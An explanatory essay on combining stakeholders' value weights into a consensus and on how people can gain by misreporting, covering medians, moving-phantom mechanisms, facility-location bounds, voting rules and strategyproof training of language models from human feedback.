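The policy results come from a simulation of April to December 2019 with real patient data. Under the averaged weights, the current policy achieved 66% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, and the optimised policy achieved 95%. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain reached 92%, so using the averaged weights added only three percentage points, mostly by improving access for disadvantaged patients. The optimised policy was also scored with the same weights used to design it, so the comparison cannot show whether patients or doctors would endorse the result.

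The weights are uncertain. Each person's estimated weights predicted 76% of that person's answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding the answers "too close to call". Respondents also disagreed about how much weight to give biologically disadvantaged patients. That weight averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is possible only if at least one respondent gave these patients about a third of the total weight. An outcome with weights this skewed would probably have a consensus weight below 0.10 at p = 1 and, before rescaling, at least 0.17 at p = ∞.

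Even so, the exponent would hardly affect the choice between the current policy and the optimised one, because the optimised policy does better on every outcome except distance, which has the lowest average weight. The exponent matters more in the choice between the optimised policy and the life-years rule. The life-years rule gains slightly more life years per heart (10.21 against 10.10) but gives transplants to a smaller share of biologically disadvantaged patients (56.2% against 59.5%).

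## Misreporting values to move the consensus

A stakeholder who knows how the group will combine its value systems may gain by reporting a false one. Suppose each of the five stakeholders wants the consensus weight on safety to be as close as possible to their own. With honest reports, the consensus is 0.38 at p = 2 and 0.50 at p = ∞. The table shows the best result each stakeholder can get by lying while the other four stay honest.

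| Stakeholder | True weight | Best report at p = 2 | New mean | Best report at p = ∞ | New midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Everyone can gain by misreporting at both exponents, and D can get exactly the consensus D wants at p = 2. A liar usually needs to know only enough about the others to guess whether the consensus will be too high or too low, and can then exaggerate in the opposite direction.

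A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. No exponent above 1 gives a strategyproof method. For finite exponents above 1, every report moves the consensus at least a little. At p = 2, one person's influence shrinks as the group grows, so one of the 795 residents in the Dutch survey can move the mean of a yes-or-no entry by at most 1/795. At p = ∞, one person's influence does not shrink, as the Dutch judgements showed.

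If all five stakeholders exaggerate, A, B and C report 0 while D and E report 1. The mean is then 0.40 and the midpoint 0.50, and no stakeholder can bring either result closer to their own value by changing only their own report. These figures are close to the honest ones, but the reports no longer show anyone's priorities. The midpoint would be 0.50 for any exaggerating group with at least one person above 0.50 and at least one below.

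### Why nobody gains by lying under the median

At p = 1 the consensus is the median weight, which is C's 0.30, so C has no reason to lie. A and B want a lower figure, but they are already below the median, so reporting even lower weights changes nothing, and reporting a weight above 0.30 can only raise the median. D and E want a higher figure, but misreporting can only lower the median or leave it unchanged. The same argument works for any odd number of people with equal influence.

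The members of a coalition also can't all gain by misreporting. To lower the median, at least one person whose true weight is at or above it must report a figure below it, and the consensus then moves further from that person's true weight.

With an even number of people, the tie-breaking rule matters. If E moves out, any weight from 0.2 to 0.3 is optimal at p = 1, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, 0.25. C can then report 0.4, which widens the range to 0.2–0.4 and moves the midpoint to 0.30, C's true weight. Taking the point in the range closest to 0.5 prevents this manipulation and still treats the two values alike. For the 34 European countries, whose two middle figures are 0.48 and 0.51, this rule gives 0.50, a tie between religiosity and permissiveness.

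### Moulin's theorem

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identified a family of strategyproof rules that includes the median. Preferences are single-peaked if a person has one favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) restates the result for rules that treat *n* people alike and use only their reported favourites. Such a rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if it returns the median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 fixed numbers.

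The fixed numbers are called phantoms, because they act like extra voters who always report the same thing. Such rules are known as generalised medians. Five stakeholders need six phantoms, and their positions determine the rule:

| Positions of the six phantoms | Rule | Consensus weight on safety |
|---|---|---|
| five at 0, one at 1 | the lowest report | 0.10 |
| three at 0, three at 1 | the ordinary median | 0.30 |
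| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | uniform phantoms | 0.40 |
| all at 0.5 | always 0.5 | 0.50 |

The last rule is strategyproof only because nobody's report affects the result. To also avoid results that everyone would want to change, one phantom has to be at 0 and another at 1. These two cancel out, which leaves *n* − 1 phantoms.

Uniform phantoms are the closest strategyproof substitute for the mean. If three of the five people put all their weight on safety and two put all of it on privacy, the ordinary median gives safety a weight of 1, whereas uniform phantoms give it 0.6, like the mean. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) call this property proportionality and prove that with two alternatives, no other continuous, strategyproof rule that treats people alike has it. In the camera example, uniform phantoms give 0.40, the figure that the mean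 reached once everyone exaggerated. The two results always coincide, so honest reports under uniform phantoms give people the same outcome as exaggerated reports under the mean.

### Three or more values

With three or more values, separate medians generally do not sum to one, and if they are rescaled to do so, people can again gain by lying. Suppose three people give safety, privacy and fairness the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The rescaled medians are about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. If the first person reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) instead, the result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the total difference between the result and that person's true weights falls from 0.43 to 0.20.

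Freeman and colleagues, who study how to divide a budget among projects, solve this problem by letting the phantoms move. In a moving-phantom mechanism, all the phantoms start at 0 and rise on a fixed schedule. At every moment, the mechanism computes the median of the reports and phantoms for each alternative, and it stops when these medians sum to one. One version, called independent markets, places the phantoms for three people at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t* and raises *t*. In their example, three people report (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Treating the three alternatives as safety, privacy and fairness gives:

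| Phantoms | Safety | Privacy | Fairness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The consensus is therefore (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Freeman and colleagues prove that every moving-phantom mechanism is strategyproof for people who judge a result by the sum of its gaps from their own weights. Their proof splits the effect of a lie into two stages. For example, the first person wants more fairness and reports (0, 0.2, 0.8) instead of the true weights (0, 0.5, 0.5). In the first stage, the phantoms stay where they were, so the lie can only push medians away from the person's true weights. Here privacy falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In the second stage, the phantoms rise to bring the sum of the medians back to one. This adds 0.2, which at best makes up for the loss in the first stage,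 but half of it goes to safety, which this person does not care about. The result is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the sum of the gaps rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

The guarantee depends on how people judge the result. The same lie raised the weight on fairness from 0.2 to 0.25, so it would benefit someone who cares only about an upcoming norm that affects nothing but fairness. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which people judge a result by the value that gets the smallest fraction of the weight they wanted for it. Two people want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), and independent markets returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The first person gets 75% of the weight they wanted on the first value. By reporting (0.82, 0.18, 0), they change the result to (0.62, 0.18, 0.2) and get at least 77.5% on every value they care about. For people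 who judge results this way, Brandt and colleagues recommend maximising the Nash product, which is then fair, efficient and strategyproof, even against coalitions. If people's preferences can take any continuous and convex form, an older theorem by Zhou shows that only dictatorships are strategyproof once the possible results vary in two or more dimensions.

Research since 2019 has mostly narrowed the options for people who minimise the sum of gaps:

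- Brandt and colleagues prove that with three or more alternatives, no mechanism is strategyproof, proportional and efficient, meaning that no other result would be better for some people and worse for none.
- De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found strategyproof mechanisms that are not moving phantoms, but proved that they offer no better fairness guarantees.
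- Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, measure a person's welfare by the overlap between their weights and the result. With four values, the highest possible total welfare can be 1.5 times what a proportional mechanism achieves, and with nine values twice as much. Their own mechanism, UtilProp, never exceeds these limits and always does at least as well as the earlier strategyproof and proportional ones.

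A group that insists on honesty therefore has to choose between proportionality and efficiency. The efficient moving-phantom mechanism minimises the total distance, as at p = 1, and strongly favours majorities. If 100 people want to give everything to one value and 99 want to give everything to another, the first value gets everything.

### What honesty costs at other exponents

A group that wants to minimize the largest gap between the consensus and any member's value can't rely on the midpoint of the lowest and highest reports if members may lie. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, study how close a strategyproof rule can get to that minimum. They describe the problem as placing a library on a street where each resident wants it near home. Any point between the lowest and highest reports has a largest gap at most twice the minimum, so the median,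 which is strategyproof, is within a factor of 2.

No strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee a largest gap of less than twice the minimum. Suppose one did, and two people report 0 and 1. The rule must pick a point strictly between them, because picking either end would leave a largest gap of 1, twice the minimum of 0.5. Suppose it picks 0.6, and the second person's true value is also 0.6. If both people report honestly, the rule must pick a point strictly between 0 and 0.6. But the second person can get exactly 0.6 by reporting 1, so the rule is not strategyproof.

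A lottery does better on average. Procaccia and Tennenholtz choose the midpoint with probability 1/2, and the lowest and highest reports with probability 1/4 each. The expected largest gap is 1.5 times the minimum, and they prove that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a lower factor. In the camera example, reporting 1.0 moves the midpoint 0.05 closer to E's true weight but puts the highest report 0.1 above it. With these probabilities the two effects cancel out, so E gains nothing by misreporting.

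The lottery is hard to recommend for an official value system, because half the time it adopts the weights of one of the two most extreme members. In the camera example, its expected largest gap is 0.6, no better than the median's. Procaccia and Tennenholtz also mention a scheme of payments that would make the exact midpoint strategyproof. Each person would pay an amount equal to how far their report moves the result, so E would owe 0.25, five times as much as A. They acknowledge that payments may be unethical in political decisions.

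Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, extend the analysis to every exponent. The median's ℓp distance is at most 2^(1−1/p) times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule without randomness has a better guarantee. The actual loss can be much smaller, as the camera example shows:

| Exponent p | Worst case for the median | Camera example |
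|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.14 |
| ∞ | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Replacing the mean with the median thus makes the result for this group only 4% worse by the standard of p = 2, but 50% worse by the egalitarian standard. Lotteries improve the guarantee at p = 2 and p = ∞. For whole-number p from 3 upwards, Feigenbaum and colleagues show that no lottery among the optimal point, individual reports and generalised medians beats the median's guarantee in large groups.

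Adopting several value systems instead of one gives people a new reason to exaggerate. If the group adopts two and everyone follows the nearer one, even minimising the total distance is no longer strategyproof. Suppose three people have a weight of 0.5, one has 0.3 and one has 0.7. The best pair is 0.5 with either 0.3 or 0.7. If the tie goes to 0.3, the person at 0.7 can report 0.8, which makes 0.5 and 0.8 the best pair and reduces this person's distance to the nearer value system from 0.2 to 0.1. If one of the two value systems is already fixed, the factor of 2 for the largest gap still applies, according to *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026).

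### Rankings and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Rankings have no equivalent of the median that works for every group. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner from rankings without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof for all possible rankings, it either always picks one particular voter's favourite or can only pick one of two fixed alternatives. The theorem doesn't apply to Moulin's rules because they assume single-peaked preferences, which exclude many rankings.

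People can change the result of a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. Suppose three people rank safety, privacy, fairness and two rank privacy, fairness, safety. Privacy wins by 7 points to 6. If two of the three who prefer safety move privacy to last place, privacy drops to 5 points and safety wins. Misreporting can also change the result under Kemeny's rule when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose two people rank safety, privacy, fairness, two rank fairness, safety, privacy, and three rank privacy, fairness, safety. The Kemeny ranking puts privacy first, although the two people who prefer fairness rank it last. If they both report safety, privacy, fairness instead, safety comes first.

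People who can submit incomplete rankings have more ways to lie. *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences* (Kruger and Terzopoulou, 2020) lists three: reversing a pair, leaving out a preference and inventing one. The ℓp method accepts blank cells, so it also lets people leave out a preference.

Computer scientists have looked to computational hardness for protection against misreporting. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that under some voting rules, working out a successful lie is NP-hard. But this doesn't protect a vote on five values, because a liar can try all 120 rankings on a laptop. Hardness also doesn't prevent simple lies that often work, such as ranking the strongest rival last. Not knowing how the others will vote is a better obstacle to lying, but opinion polls and published results from earlier rounds can reveal this.

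### False judgements

Lying about judgements can be far more effective than lying about weights. Suppose E cares only about getting the corridor cameras approved. At p = 2 the cameras score −0.02. E can raise the score to 0 by reporting a weight of 1.0 on safety. If E instead claims that the cameras improve privacy, and scores them +1 rather than −0.4, the average judgement by privacy rises to −0.12 and the cameras score +0.15. E does not have to lower any other judgement to do this.

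Using median judgements blocks this lie, since the other four still report −0.4. Judgements don't have to sum to one, so nobody can bring a single median closer to their own view by lying. However, people may care more about the decision than about any single entry. Suppose A to D judge the cameras by privacy at −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, and E judges them at −0.6 but still supports them because of safety. The median is −0.5. If E denies the harm to privacy and reports +1, the median becomes −0.4 and the cameras' score at the median weights rises from −0.17 to −0.10, as E wants.

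Shared judgements prevent members from misreporting their own, but whoever writes the shared ones can still misreport them. Judgements are easier to check than weights, though. The group can ask E to explain how cameras would improve privacy, but nobody can verify how much E cares about safety.

### Holding out in consensus rounds

In a process with several rounds, people can also refuse to move. In the earlier example, a moderator repeatedly asked the person furthest from the mean to move halfway towards it, starting with E. If E refuses and the moderator turns to A, A's weight on safety rises from 0.10 to 0.24 and the mean rises to 0.41. The camera norm now counts as aligned, although only A, who cooperated, has become more convinced of it.

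The moderator could ignore anyone who refuses to move, which would lower the mean to 0.25 across the remaining four people. But this would also let a majority easily exclude a sincere dissenter. Minimum-cost consensus can also be manipulated if people report their own costs of changing their minds, because the whole group moves to E's position if E reports a high enough cost.

*What is the optimal way to lie?* (Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram, 2025) models one liar in a group whose other members keep moving towards the opinions they hear. The liar never changes their mind and can present a different opinion to each person. In a simulation with 50 people, the liar's best strategy was usually to claim the most extreme opinion on the far side of their true one, then switch to the truth once the others were close to it. The paper compares this to the negotiations for the Good Friday Agreement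 in Northern Ireland, in which both sides inflated early progress before settling on a milder account.

As in DeGroot's model, a stakeholder who never changes position eventually brings the group to their opinion even without lying, as long as the others keep listening. Lying only speeds this up. Suppose five stakeholders repeatedly average each other's stated weights, except that E always states the same one. If E states its true weight of 0.9, the others reach 0.81 after nine rounds. If E states 1.0 instead, they reach 0.90 in the same time. A rule against false statements would therefore do little about the main problem, which is that E never listens to the others.

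When many people lie at once, some of the effects may cancel out. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models a platform that merges opinions from several networks into one consensus, with everyone choosing what to report on each network. Merging the networks dilutes manipulation by default. In equilibrium, the distortion equals the covariance between people's opinions and their scope to manipulate. The consensus therefore barely changes if the people with the most scope hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else, but if they mostly hold one view, it shifts towards that view.

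### False confidence bounds

In the method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, people state how far they are willing to concede, and they can lie about that too. In the camera example with bounds of 0.15, D joined a group that settled on a safety weight of about 0.15, well below D's own 0.4. D could avoid this by declaring a bound of 0.05, which breaks the link with C and leaves D alone with a perfect utility. If enough people do the same, the method returns a list of individuals instead of agreements.

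Claiming too wide a bound achieves less, because the smaller of two people's bounds decides whether they are linked. E can't join the others just by claiming to be flexible. But E could report a weight of 0.5, which is close enough to D's to link them, and then pull the group upwards from inside. Glendinning and colleagues also find that when people listen only to similar opinions, a liar has to stay just within range.

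The utility function creates another incentive to misreport because it gives extreme weights far more influence. If A reports 0.07 instead of 0.1, the weight that A to D agree on falls from 0.15 to 0.11, close to A's true weight. The same lie would move the mean of the four weights by less than 0.01.

### Learning values from behaviour

Inferring values from what people do, as Liscio and colleagues recommend, weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies people who first make choices for themselves while a robot watches. The robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose options they like less, which makes misleading it less tempting. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal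 their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

That condition is hard to meet for a consensus value system, which may govern decisions for years after a short period of observation. Suppose E could get the cameras installed by taking a long detour around the corridor every night for a month. If the cameras then stay for ten years, the detour may well be worth it. The incentive is weaker when the data come from ordinary behaviour that people have strong reasons not to change, and when they don't know who will use the data. But collecting data this way raises problems of consent.

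The Dutch energy survey is a weaker safeguard against misreporting than it may appear. Residents gave up nothing by dividing the points and writing reasons, so a resident who wanted to promote self-determination could mention it more often.

### Strategic feedback to language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called labellers compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Labellers may have reasons to lie about their preferences if they know their choices will shape a model that many others use. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), earlier research found that standard training implicitly combines labellers' preferences by the Borda count, so it has the weakness described above.

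Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two methods designed for labellers who disagree are not strategyproof. One maximises average welfare, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the welfare of the worst-off. They also show that a single liar can make the first method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The method treats this report as true and produces a policy that suits the liar on the features that do matter.

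Their main theorem is that removing the incentive to misreport can do just as much harm. With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one labeller, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be worthless to everyone.

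Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of an answer, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then takes the median weight on each feature and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound on the loss of welfare includes a term proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of labellers, so keeping this term the same when the number of labellers doubles takes four times as many comparisons from each.

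Separate medians are safe if developers can adjust every feature independently, within fixed limits. Increasing one feature then doesn't require lowering another, so the medians are safe for the same reason as the median of a single value weight. The assumption is plausible for features such as politeness and accuracy, but much less plausible for caution and helpfulness, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests is likely to refuse some harmless ones too. Labellers are also most likely to disagree about this kind of trade-off.
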